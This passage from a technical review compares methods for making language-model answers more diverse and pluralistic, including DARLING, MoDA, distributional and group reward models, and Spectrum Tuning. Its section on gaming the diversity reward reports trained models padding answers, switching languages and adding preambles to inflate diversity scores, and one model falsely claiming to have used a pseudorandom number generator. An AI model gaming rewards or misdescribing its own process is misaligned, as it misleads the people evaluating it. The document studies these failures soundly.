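DARLING leads in every column at both sizes. It also kept its advantage over GRPO when quality was plotted against diversity at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. The DivPO baseline is probably fair, since DivPO's lead author, Lanchantin, also worked on DARLING.

For the 8B model, though, DARLING mostly prevented a further loss of diversity. The trained model's 5.49 distinct answers are close to the starting model's 5.28 and well below the count Samuel and colleagues reported for the Llama base model. Only the 70B model became clearly more varied.

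Li and colleagues ran ablations, changing one part of the method at a time, to show where the 8B gains came from. "Division" means dividing by the standard deviation.

| Reward for the 8B model | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, with division (ordinary GRPO) | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality, without division | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality × diversity, with division | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
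| Quality × diversity, without division (DARLING) | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |
| Quality + diversity | 53.2 | 69.2 | 5.23 |
| Quality × new four-word runs | 53.8 | 71.9 | 3.59 |

Dropping the division accounts for 3.9 points of DARLING's 6.5-point lead over GRPO on AlpacaEval and 7.0 points of its 7.7-point lead on ArenaHard, so a GRPO run with the same change would have been a fairer baseline for quality. Without the diversity reward, the diversity count stays near 2 with or without the division. The full gain in diversity requires both adding the reward and dropping the division.

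Li and colleagues found that multiplying quality and diversity worked only slightly better than adding them after putting both on the same scale. The method in the last row rewards runs of four tokens that appear in no other answer. AI judges rated its answers well, but the answers repeated the same ideas more often.

### Mathematics

For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether two solutions use the same strategy, using labels from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The quality reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an unusual but wrong solution received no reward.

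Two Qwen3 base models were trained on 10,000 problems and tested on four sets of competition problems. The table gives the average percentage solved.

| Model | Training | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 23.4 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | DARLING | 26.9 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | GRPO | 32.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | DARLING | 36.1 | 70.2 |

The paper's text gives the 14B model's gain with one attempt as 1.9 percentage points, but its full results average out to the 3.9 shown here. Three of the four sets have only 30 problems each, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain. On HMMT, the hardest set, the 4B base model solved 27.1% of the problems within 128 attempts, compared with 26.7% after training with GRPO and 39.2% after training with DARLING. Just making the most likely solution more probable could hardly produce that increase.

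### A quality threshold for every prompt

Outside mathematics, DARLING's product of quality and diversity can reward a wrong answer more than a correct one. Suppose seven of eight answers to a factual question are correct and match, each with a quality of 0.9, and the eighth is wrong and scores 0.2. Each correct answer differs from only one of the other seven, so its reward drops to 0.9 × 1/7, or about 0.13. The wrong answer differs from all seven, so it keeps its 0.2, and training makes it more likely.

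*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, short for mode-conditioned diversity alignment, which pays for diversity only when an answer is good enough. Before training, the original model answers each prompt five times and a reward model scores the results. The threshold for that prompt is

lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. This is below the original model's average of 5, so at that setting the rule screens out bad answers without requiring the rest to beat that average.

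During training, the model answers each prompt once under each of six short instructions, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". An answer above the threshold receives a diversity reward based on its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five. If five answers are identical and one is unusual, the five receive no diversity reward, whereas using the average distance would give them some. Every answer also receives a separate quality reward, and penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role.

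The role numbers mean nothing at the start, but training links them to different kinds of answers. Users can then cycle through the roles to get varied answers or leave them out to get one ordinary answer, a choice that DARLING doesn't offer.

*Forty Shades of Blue* tests MoDA on Qwen3-8B with written reasoning turned off. MoDA raised the Vendi score, the effective number of different answers among ten responses to an Infinity-Chat prompt, from 1.83 to 4.40. DivPO reached 2.86, and two DARLING runs reached 2.33 and 2.15. Average accuracy on seven standard tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2% with MoDA and to 66.2% with DivPO, but fell to 57.9% and 62.7% in the DARLING runs.

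The paper plots these accuracies against diversity, but it measures accuracy on answers from the model without roles and diversity on answers from the model with roles. When the paper scores the varied answers themselves, the results are mixed. NoveltyBench utility rose from 4.58 to 5.47, while ratings fell from 4.03 to 3.80 for scientific hypotheses and from 4.25 to 3.96 for proposed research papers.

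With written reasoning turned on, the Vendi score reached 9.04 out of 10, and the average similarity between answers to one prompt was 0.09. That similarity is about as low as Jiang and colleagues' baseline for unrelated prompts, though they used a different embedding model. Some of these answers probably strayed from the request, and NoveltyBench utility fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The milder version also produced answers that strayed. When asked for Black's reply to a chess opening, one of its roles gave another move for White.

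The threshold still makes a large difference. A set of shorter training runs replaced it with a plain weighted sum of quality and diversity. At a diversity weight of 1, the model answered 68.0% of test questions correctly when using its roles, and its Vendi score was 2.33. At a weight of 10, the Vendi score rose to 9.64, but accuracy fell to 5.7%. MoDA, with the threshold and a diversity weight of 100, had 71.6% accuracy and a Vendi score of 2.69.

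### Gaming the diversity reward

A model can increase a diversity reward through changes that nobody would call diversity. When Li and colleagues rewarded new four-token sequences in mathematics, the model learned to keep writing after solving the problem. One solution continues past its final answer with remarks on which parts were tough, what the writer had learned and how hard the problem was. Other solutions switched to another language. Both behaviors produce word sequences that no other answer contains. Single-attempt accuracy was slightly below that of ordinary GRPO.

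Embeddings and trained classifiers are harder to fool this way, but a model can still exploit them in other ways. Without MoDA's language penalty, the model sometimes mixed languages, which lowered quality. One MoDA model, built on GLM-4-9B, began its answers with needless preambles, which the reward model failed to penalize. Removing the preambles raised the model's NoveltyBench utility from 2.74 to 3.30.

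If the classifier treats a new justification as a new answer, training will favour justifications, whether or not they are true. Examples in the DARLING paper suggest this problem. Asked to name a single online shop for wallets, with no explanation, the original 70B model named Amazon four times. The DARLING model named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, and justified each choice at length. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons. When asked to pick a number, the DARLING model chose 53 in two of four tries. In all four, it claimed to have used a "cryptographically strong pseudorandom number generator", which it did not have.

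*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) uses three defences. It caps the diversity reward, reduces its weight as training goes on, and gives it only for correct solutions. The third suits mathematics, where software can check the answer.

For short stories, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, use a quality threshold as MoDA does, but they define diversity by hand. An AI judge labels each story with one of nine genres, three styles and three tones. The reward is highest when the stories in a group are spread evenly over the labels and share few names. A limit on how many names count stops the model from diluting repeated names by adding many characters. They keep standard word and embedding measures out of the reward, so training doesn't directly optimize the measures they later use for testing. On those tests,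 diversity was more than 9% higher on average than with alternative methods. The labels can still miss similarities between stories, since a mystery and a romance can share a plot.

### Errors by classifiers and judges

DARLING's classifier for general prompts agreed with human labels on 78 of 100 test pairs. If its errors were random and equally common in both directions, an answer identical to all the others would average a diversity of 0.22 instead of 0, and a completely different answer would average 0.78 instead of 1. Training would still favor answers that differ, but less strongly. Consistent errors are more serious because the model can learn to exploit them.

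NoveltyBench can't reliably reveal such errors, because it counts distinct answers with a classifier trained on the same human labels as Li and colleagues' classifier. Both may well misjudge the same answers. The mathematics classifier's 89% score measures agreement with Llama's labels rather than with mathematicians.

All the win rates also came from AI judges, with GPT-4o judging AlpacaEval and ArenaHard and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judging EQ-Bench. Training the 8B model with plain GRPO on general chat prompts raised its win rate on ArenaHard's mathematics and coding prompts from 6.4% to 33.9%. The model is unlikely to have become that much better at either, so presentation probably explains part of the gain, even though the score corrects for length and formatting. DARLING scored 31.1% on those prompts, slightly below GRPO but within the margin of error.

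Judges do better with narrow questions. In the story study, the AI judge agreed with people on labels for genre, style and tone 89.9% of the time, while people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time.

### Whether diversity improves quality

Li and colleagues argue that rewarding diversity also improves answers, because a model that tries more approaches is more likely to find a good one for training to reinforce. Their mathematics results support this, since a program checked the answers and dropping the division had almost no effect there. The evidence from chat prompts is weaker. DARLING scored 2.6 points higher than GRPO without the division on AlpacaEval and 0.7 points higher on ArenaHard, where the difference is well within the margin of error.

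MoDA offers some further evidence. A version trained only on the quality reward reached 63.2% on the seven standard tests, ten points below full MoDA. But over 80% of MoDA's improvement over the original model came from two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, on which the original had scored only 22.2% and 48.4%. Turning on written reasoning raised the original model's scores to 64.9% and 70.9% without further training, and MoDA's average advantage then shrank to one point. Much of the gain may therefore reflect abilities that the original model had but did not use when answering directly.

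In an outside test, DARLING improved quality without clearly increasing diversity. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, trained Qwen3-8B with DARLING's original settings and collected 64 answers to each of NoveltyBench's 100 curated prompts. An AI judge's quality rating rose from 90.5 to 93.6 out of 100. The number of distinct answers rose from 18.1 to 20.5, which is within the margin of error, and average embedding distance fell slightly. The answers had also become long and heavily formatted. Albalak and colleagues were testing a rival method, and they used a different model and reward model, so their result doesn't refute the Llama results. It does show that DARLING's gains in diversity don't always carry over.

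They also tried multiplying quality by average embedding distance. This doubled the number of distinct answers to 37.1, but quality fell to 87.5 and many answers shrank to a single short line. Adding a reward for differing from the original model's answers lowered quality further, to 77.3. Sampling 64 answers per prompt in training instead of eight, which should have helped if too little exploration were the main problem, lowered quality to 69.1 and the number of distinct answers to 24.5.

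*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result for research ideas. A model was trained to propose ideas, with rewards based on how well they worked when software carried them out. Adding a diversity reward kept the ideas from becoming more alike but did not make them work better.

Albalak and colleagues' own method leaves the answering model unchanged. They train a second model to write a short piece of advice for each request, such as building a scene around an object from the wrong era, and reward advice that leads to good and varied answers. With new advice for each answer, Qwen3-8B gave 45.3 distinct answers out of 64, while quality fell from 90.5 to 85.7. The same advice model worked with four commercial models it had never trained with, multiplying their distinct answers by between 4.5 and 10 without lowering quality. The method takes two model calls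 per answer instead of one.

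## Reward models that represent disagreement between people

DivPO, MARA and DARLING use a reward model that gives each answer one score. The score combines the choices of many raters, so it can't show that they disagreed. Some researchers have therefore changed what the reward model learns.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) shows how people's wishes conflict with the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like comfort drawn from their faith, and others would prefer a secular reply. Suppose half the raters are religious and half are secular, and there is also a bland reply that only offers condolences. The scores in the table are made up.

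| Reply | Score from religious raters | Score from secular raters |
|---|---|---|
| Faith | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Secular | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| Bland | 0 | 0 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, 90% of religious raters and 10% of secular raters prefer the faith reply to the secular one, so the raters as a whole split evenly. They also split evenly between the bland reply and either of the others. A model with one score per reply can fit these data only by scoring all three equally, even though two of them divide the raters and the third leaves everybody indifferent.

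When the replies get equal scores, training doesn't change the policy. If the reference model writes the secular reply 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the trained policy will too. If one group were larger, the ordinary objective would exaggerate its majority. Setting α = 1 in Soft Preference Learning avoids this, but the pooled score still doesn't show which replies are disputed.

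*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, the pooled score ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to another one. This voting rule gives little weight to how strongly raters feel. In the paper's example, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information barely inconveniences them and matters a great deal to poorer students, yet the pooled score favours leaving it out. The rule can also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

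### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model could respect such disagreement. Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question, which are those with some evidence behind them or the support of a large part of the population. Steerable pluralism means faithfully reflecting a particular perspective when asked to. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

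For the grieving user, an Overton-pluralistic model would offer both religious and secular comfort in one reply. A steerable model would offer religious comfort once it knew the user was religious. A distributionally pluralistic model would offer religious comfort half the time and secular comfort half the time. Only distributional pluralism requires repeated answers to the same neutral prompt to differ. An Overton-pluralistic model could give everyone the same balanced reply every time.

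Presenting the range of reasonable answers requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor decision can make a fringe view look as credible as the others. Steering a model towards a broad group can produce stereotypes. Matching a population's opinions reproduces the harmful ones in proportion, and it isn't obvious whose opinions a general chatbot should match. A survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), argues that any claim of pluralism should therefore name the people whose judgments define success, such as a whole population, a country or a subgroup.

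Sorensen and colleagues also found signs that alignment reduces distributional pluralism. They compared how models and Americans answered international opinion questions, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance rose from 0.37 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model to 0.53 for the aligned version, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. For GPT-3, the distance fell on a personality questionnaire, but the researchers weren't sure which training its two versions had received.

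### A distribution of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. The simpler version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ and treats the scores as normally distributed. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

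where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training maximizes the probability of the raters' choices, as for an ordinary reward model. A categorical version learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, which allows a distribution with two peaks.

In the grief example, the ideal model would learn a mean of 0 for every reply, with a standard deviation of 1.1 for the faith and secular replies and 0 for the bland one. It can't learn these spreads from comparisons among the three replies, because the formula gives 50% for equal means whatever the spreads are. It needs comparisons with other replies. Suppose everyone gives a rude reply a score of −3.3. Raters would then prefer the bland reply to the rude one 96.4% of the time and the faith reply to the rude one 94.4% of the time. Only that gap of two percentage points shows that the faith reply divides people, so estimating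 the spread takes a lot of data.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds information to the mean-and-variance model through two anchors and uses four datasets in which several people judged each comparison. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares learned distributions with repeated human ratings. The ratings often formed clusters or opposite camps instead of scattering around an average, and the learned distributions had several peaks more often when people disagreed more.

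Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on Anthropic's preference data, in which raters judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. To measure how much the missing information mattered, they calculated

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²)

which is the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined. It thus detected the conflict without knowing which instruction the raters had followed.

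A policy can maximize either the mean of each score distribution or a low quantile, which is a score the answer will almost certainly exceed. The researchers tried both on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful reply. The jailbreak rate in the table is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one.

| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
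|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, using the 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The benefit came from penalizing answers with a wide spread of scores. Learning a distribution didn't help by itself, since both versions did worse than the single score when they used the mean. The penalty makes sense for jailbreaks, where a reply that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other should be ranked lower.

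In the grief example, the same caution removes variety. The low quantile is −1.1 for the faith and secular replies and 0 for the bland one. With β = 0.1, the probability of each of the first two replies falls by a factor of exp(1.1/0.1), about 60,000, relative to the bland reply. The policy would write the bland reply 99.97% of the time, compared with 5% for the reference model.

The distributions also don't show who disagrees. The loss treats the scores of two answers as independent draws, so it doesn't capture that the people who like the faith-based reply are the ones who dislike the secular one.

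### A hidden variable for each rater

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, keep track of the people. Their method gives each rater a vector z, a short list of numbers that stands for whatever shapes that person's choices. No one labels these vectors. An encoder reads a few of the rater's past comparisons and outputs a normal distribution q over possible values of z, and the reward model then scores an answer for a given z:

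P(A over B, given z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, z) − r(B, z))))

The encoder and the reward model train together to maximize

E[log P(rater's choices, given z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

where p(z) is a standard normal distribution. The KL term here has nothing to do with the reference model. It stops the encoder from memorizing each rater and keeps similar people close together.

The policy also takes z as an input. Training samples z from p(z) and rewards the policy according to r(y, z). Afterwards, a new user compares a few pairs of replies, the encoder infers that user's z from the comparisons, and the policy uses it to generate replies.

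In the grief example, z only has to separate religious from secular users. At β = 0.1, each user would receive the reply that suits them more than 99.9% of the time. The population would see both replies, but a user who asked ten times would get the same one each time. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists personalized reward models as a method for this kind of diversity, called steerable pluralism. Drawing a new z at random for each request would instead give every user a mixture of the two replies.

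Comparisons pose a problem for this design because they show only the differences between scores. Scores of 100 and 50 fit a choice as well as scores of 50 and 0. Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different values of z, which made the policy hard to train. They replaced each answer's reward with the average probability that the rater would prefer it to another answer. This average is again a Borda count, but for one person. For a religious rater, the faith reply would get 0.825, the bland one 0.5 and the secular one 0.175.

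The language experiments used simulated raters, some of whom always chose the more helpful reply and others the more honest one. A version of the method built on GPT-2 predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a single score and 49.6% for distributional preference learning. With four kinds of rater, the figures were 61.5%, 53.5% and 52.9%. The researchers had removed comparisons on which all the raters agreed, so a model without information about the rater could hardly do better than chance.

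The paper trained policies only in simulated mazes and kitchens, where a robot had to put a bowl wherever a particular user wanted it. Asking each user the most informative questions gave the same performance with half as many comparisons. For language models, the paper reports the reward model's accuracy but not the output of a chatbot trained with it.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that training can produce a reward model that ignores the hidden variable z and acts as an ordinary single-score model. They observed this on the same kind of helpfulness and honesty data. On a much simpler dataset about favourite pets, the method worked with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but failed with an 8-billion-parameter one. Kim and Kim suggest that a strong reward model can explain most choices from the text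 alone, while noisy comparisons make z hard to learn.

To detect the failure, they reversed every choice a rater had made and fed the result to the encoder. An encoder that has learned something should place this imaginary opposite rater on the other side of the space. In the failed models, the two raters received the same vector. The remedy adds a penalty to the loss,

½ × (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap))

where μ and μ_swap are the average vectors for the real rater and the reversed one. The penalty is zero when the vectors point in opposite directions and one when they point the same way. Together with a more flexible encoder, it reduced the failures and improved the prediction of preferences.

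Two other methods address the lack of information about each user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) represents each user as a distribution, so that training accounts for the uncertainty of having few ratings. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) builds a written persona for each user and adds it to the reward model's prompt.

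### A reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, work with groups of raters instead of individuals. They prove that a single reward model must misrepresent a group whose preferences stand apart, however much data it has. The gap between the pooled reward parameters and the group's own is at least

ε × (1 − η) / (4D)

where η is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is a limit on the size of the numbers that describe an answer. The smaller and more unusual the group, the worse the guaranteed error.

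MaxMin-RLHF first sorts raters into a chosen number of groups. It starts with one reward model per group, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, and retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters. It then repeats the assignment and retraining. With two groups of simulated raters, all the assignments were correct after four rounds.

One policy then serves all the groups by maximizing the reward of whichever is worst off:

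min over groups u of E[r_u(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In the grief example, a policy that always wrote the faith reply would give secular raters −1.1. Both groups average 0 if the policy writes the two disputed replies equally often or always writes the bland one. The KL penalty determines the optimum, which is 44.7% faith, 44.7% secular and 10.5% bland when training starts from the reference model's 5%, 90% and 5%. Unlike training on the single score, this training makes the answers more varied.

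*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) rewrites the problem in a form that helps explain this result. The best policy for the worst-off group is also the ordinary RLHF optimum for a weighted average of the group rewards:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(Σ λ_u × r_u(y) / β) / Z

The weights λ_u add up to one. In the example, they are 0.57 for religious raters and 0.43 for secular ones. The paper also says that all the weight falls on a single group, but the example is an exception. If all the weight were on religious raters, the policy would almost always produce the faith reply, and secular raters would be worse off.

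The objective doesn't include group sizes, so the policy would write the faith and secular replies equally often even if only 5% of raters were religious. This protects small minorities, but it isn't distributional pluralism, which would require the faith reply 5% of the time.

The objective also requires scores that can be compared between groups, which raters' choices between responses don't provide. Adding 5 to every score for religious raters would change none of their predicted choices, but secular raters would then always count as worst off, and the policy would be optimized only for them. Developers have to set a common zero point, for example by making each group's average reward under the reference model zero, and this choice can change the resulting policy.

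Chakraborty and colleagues tested how well a single reward model predicts a minority's preferences, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted 70.4% of one group's choices. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, accuracy fell to 42.0% for that group and was 71.6% for the majority. They then trained Tülu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with the original's. On one of three datasets, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.8% of comparisons by one group's standards and 55.6% by the other's. Training with a single reward model won 56.0% and 45.0% when the reward model was built from the ten-to-one data, and 55.9% and 52.6% when it was built from balanced data. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so MaxMin-RLHF's small lead over the single reward model built from balanced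 data may be due to chance.

In practice, small minorities gain less than the objective is meant to give them. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that under MaxMin-RLHF a minority's results approached the majority's only once the minority reached about 20%, because a reward model trained on few comparisons is inaccurate. SharedRep-RLHF learns features of good answers from everyone's data and uses each group's own data only to learn how to weight those features. This raised win rates by up to 20%.

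### Whether outputs become more varied

MaxMin-RLHF increased variety in the grief example partly because the bland reply was no better than a fair mixture of the other two. Suppose the bland reply is replaced by a compromise that mentions faith lightly and offers practical advice, and both groups give it 0.5. The compromise has a probability of 5% in the reference model. The table shows the optimal policy for each design when β = 0.1 and each richer model has learned the true scores.

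| What the policy maximizes | Faith | Secular | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 1.6% | 28.8% | 69.6% |
| Mean of a score distribution | 0.6% | 10.8% | 88.7% |
| Low quantile of a score distribution | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| Hidden variable, religious user | 99.8% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Hidden variable, secular user | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| Reward of the worst-off group | 2.7% | 2.7% | 94.6% |

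Every richer reward model gives each user less varied answers than the single score does, because each design still assigns one number to each answer (a mean, a quantile, a personal reward or a weighted average of groups). The ordinary objective then magnifies small differences in that number. The compromise may well be the best reply, but a developer who wants repeated samples to differ can't expect to achieve that by modeling disagreement better.

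Chakraborty and colleagues' smaller experiment worked the same way. An 80% majority preferred positive film reviews and a 20% minority preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF made GPT-2 write long positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF made it write short positive ones. Short positive reviews satisfied both groups, so the policy became fairer without having to become more varied.

The other published results also don't measure output diversity, so they don't show how many different answers a trained model would write to the same prompt. Poddar and colleagues measured how well a reward model predicted each person's choices, as did Kim and Kim. Mukherjee and colleagues measured scores and win rates for minorities. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) finds that averaging serves minorities poorly, but it changes only the reward-learning stage and leaves the effects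 on deployed models to later work.

Overton pluralism may not require separate models for different communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to set out several views within one answer.

A developer who does want variety between samples can specify it directly. Dierking and colleagues add a target distribution of viewpoints to the RLHF objective and keep it separate from the reward. Suppose the target share for viewpoint s is q(s), and the policy must match it exactly. The optimum for an answer y that expresses s is then

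π(y) = q(s) × π_RLHF(y) / π_RLHF(s)

where π_RLHF is the ordinary optimum and π_RLHF(s) is the total probability it gives to answers expressing s. The reward still decides which faith replies are best, but it no longer decides how often the model offers one. With a target of half faith and half secular, the compromise reply would disappear however highly people rated it, unless the developer gave it a share too.

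In practice, Dierking and colleagues require the policy only to stay close to the target, and they use a judging model to classify the viewpoint each answer expresses. In their experiments, training improved the reward on one cultural value while moving the model's default positions on another closer to the target. The method requires someone to choose the viewpoints and their shares, and a reward model's data can only inform that choice.

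### Varying the answers that raters see

A reward model cannot learn a preference between replies that raters never got to compare. If all the candidate replies to the grieving user are secular, religious raters can only pick the secular reply they dislike least. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is the usual situation, because developers collect candidates by sampling from models whose answers are already alike.

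Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies, three of them selected to express different values. The researchers focused on two contrasts from the World Values Survey: traditional against secular values, and physical and economic security against self-expression. They then had 21 models answer the same requests freely, and used GPT-4o to classify the replies. The models' English replies leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive values and covered the preferences of only 41% of participants. Raising the temperature didn't reliably widen the range.

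Prompting one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" produced more varied sets than sampling four responses separately. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one response favouring security rose from 30% to 53%. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

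Zhang and colleagues tested whether the candidates affected learning by training Llama models towards each of the four values, using SFT, DPO and GRPO. Models trained on ordinary candidates beat the originals only slightly more often than chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. Models trained on negatively correlated candidates from one model won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so how it interprets traditional values affects the win rates. The experiments show that the new data make neglected preferences learnable, but because they trained each model towards a single value, they don't show whether the resulting models give varied answers.

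The researchers used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt. They can also study individual preferences, because the median rater completed 26 conversations.

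### Data, privacy and mistaken raters

This kind of data is expensive. Zhang and colleagues paid raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and ten opinions on one prompt cost about as much as single opinions on ten prompts. Even ten opinions give only a rough estimate of how people are divided. If the population is evenly split, ten random raters will divide 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains automatic raters to estimate the share of people who would prefer an answer, but this training also requires human judgments.

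Personal reward models also need data about identifiable people. A vector that separates religious from secular users is in effect a guess about each user's religion, even if nobody labels it that way. Federated learning reduces the privacy risk by keeping the raw data on users' devices and sharing only model updates. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts variational preference learning to this setting. *APPA* (2026) adapts RLHF with several groups to the same setting and reports both the average group's result and the worst-off group's.

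Group-based methods require someone to choose the number of groups, but people may not fall into groups at all. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, preferences varied widely within every country, but participants' scores had a single peak near the balanced position. Sorting these participants into two groups would create a division that isn't in the data. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports clustered ratings, which suggest that some answers do divide people sharply, so the right number of groups may differ between prompts.

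The hardest problem is distinguishing differences in viewpoint from mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues include careless and irrational choices in their definition of hidden context, so a wide score distribution can reflect different values or poor judgment. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) attributes a similar spread to the model's own uncertainty. Treating every disagreement in the chat data that Slocum and colleagues used as a difference in viewpoint would preserve a good deal of random error.

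MaxMin-RLHF is especially prone to this problem because it ignores group size. Suppose 5% of raters believe a false medical claim as firmly as the other 95% reject it. If the software puts them in a group of their own, the optimal policy could repeat the claim about half the time. The same ambiguity affects the outputs. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's Think model still contradicted itself across repeated answers about contested values, but could not tell whether it was expressing several positions or was incoherent.

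## Fine-tuning on distributions of answers

A developer who has many valid answers to the same task can train a model to reproduce their spread without scoring any of them. The next-token loss of ordinary supervised training already favours the right proportions. Suppose 70% of people's metaphors for time use a river and 30% use a thief, and a model writes about rivers with probability q and thieves otherwise. Its average loss is

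−0.7 × log q − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when q = 0.7. A model that writes about rivers 99% of the time has a loss of 1.39 because it gives almost no probability to thieves. In general, the average loss equals the entropy of the data plus KL(data ‖ π), so the best policy matches the data distribution exactly, and no reward multiplies the majority's share.

Ordinary SFT uses the same loss but still narrows a model's outputs. Its data usually contain one reply per prompt, often from few sources, such as the two teacher models used for Olmo 3's Think branch, so a model that fits the data well learns a narrow distribution.

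### Many answers in one training example

Each training example in *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) describes one task, then lists many answers to it in random order. For "a random country in Asia", the answers might be Brunei, Lebanon, Singapore and Laos. Some tasks pair each answer with an input, such as the survey question it responds to.

The loss covers only the answers and the marker that ends each one. The model predicts the first answer from the description alone, so it minimizes the loss by spreading its probability over all the answers that fit. It predicts each later answer from the description and the earlier answers, so it learns to adjust its distribution to the answers it has seen. A fifth of the training examples omit the description, and in those the loss skips the first answer. The model sees the data only once, which limits how much it can memorize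 particular answers.

The data come from Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many tasks contain a series of one person's survey answers, film ratings or judgments about offensive comments. Others are lists of interchangeable texts, such as haiku and baby names, or the results of random coin flips and card draws. Sorensen and colleagues trained on about 38,800 sequences and tested on tasks from separate sources.

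They fine-tuned the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each run took 16 to 30 hours on four A100 GPUs.

### Covering the valid answers

To measure coverage, the researchers wrote 22 tasks whose answers a program can check, such as naming a chemical element or a prime number. They drew 100 answers per task at a temperature of 1 and counted the distinct valid answers. The table gives the average count over the tasks and the three model families.

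| Version | Description only | Three examples only | Description and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Aligned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

The aligned models usually gave valid answers but repeated them. The base models gave valid answers less than 20% of the time when given only a description, but three examples brought them close to the models trained with Spectrum Tuning. The main gain from Spectrum Tuning is therefore that a model can follow a description without examples and still give varied answers.

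Any difference in spelling counts as a new answer, so "Tue" and "Tuesday" count as two where the task allows both. But even with each version at its best sampling temperature, Spectrum Tuning gave the largest number of valid answers in eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt.

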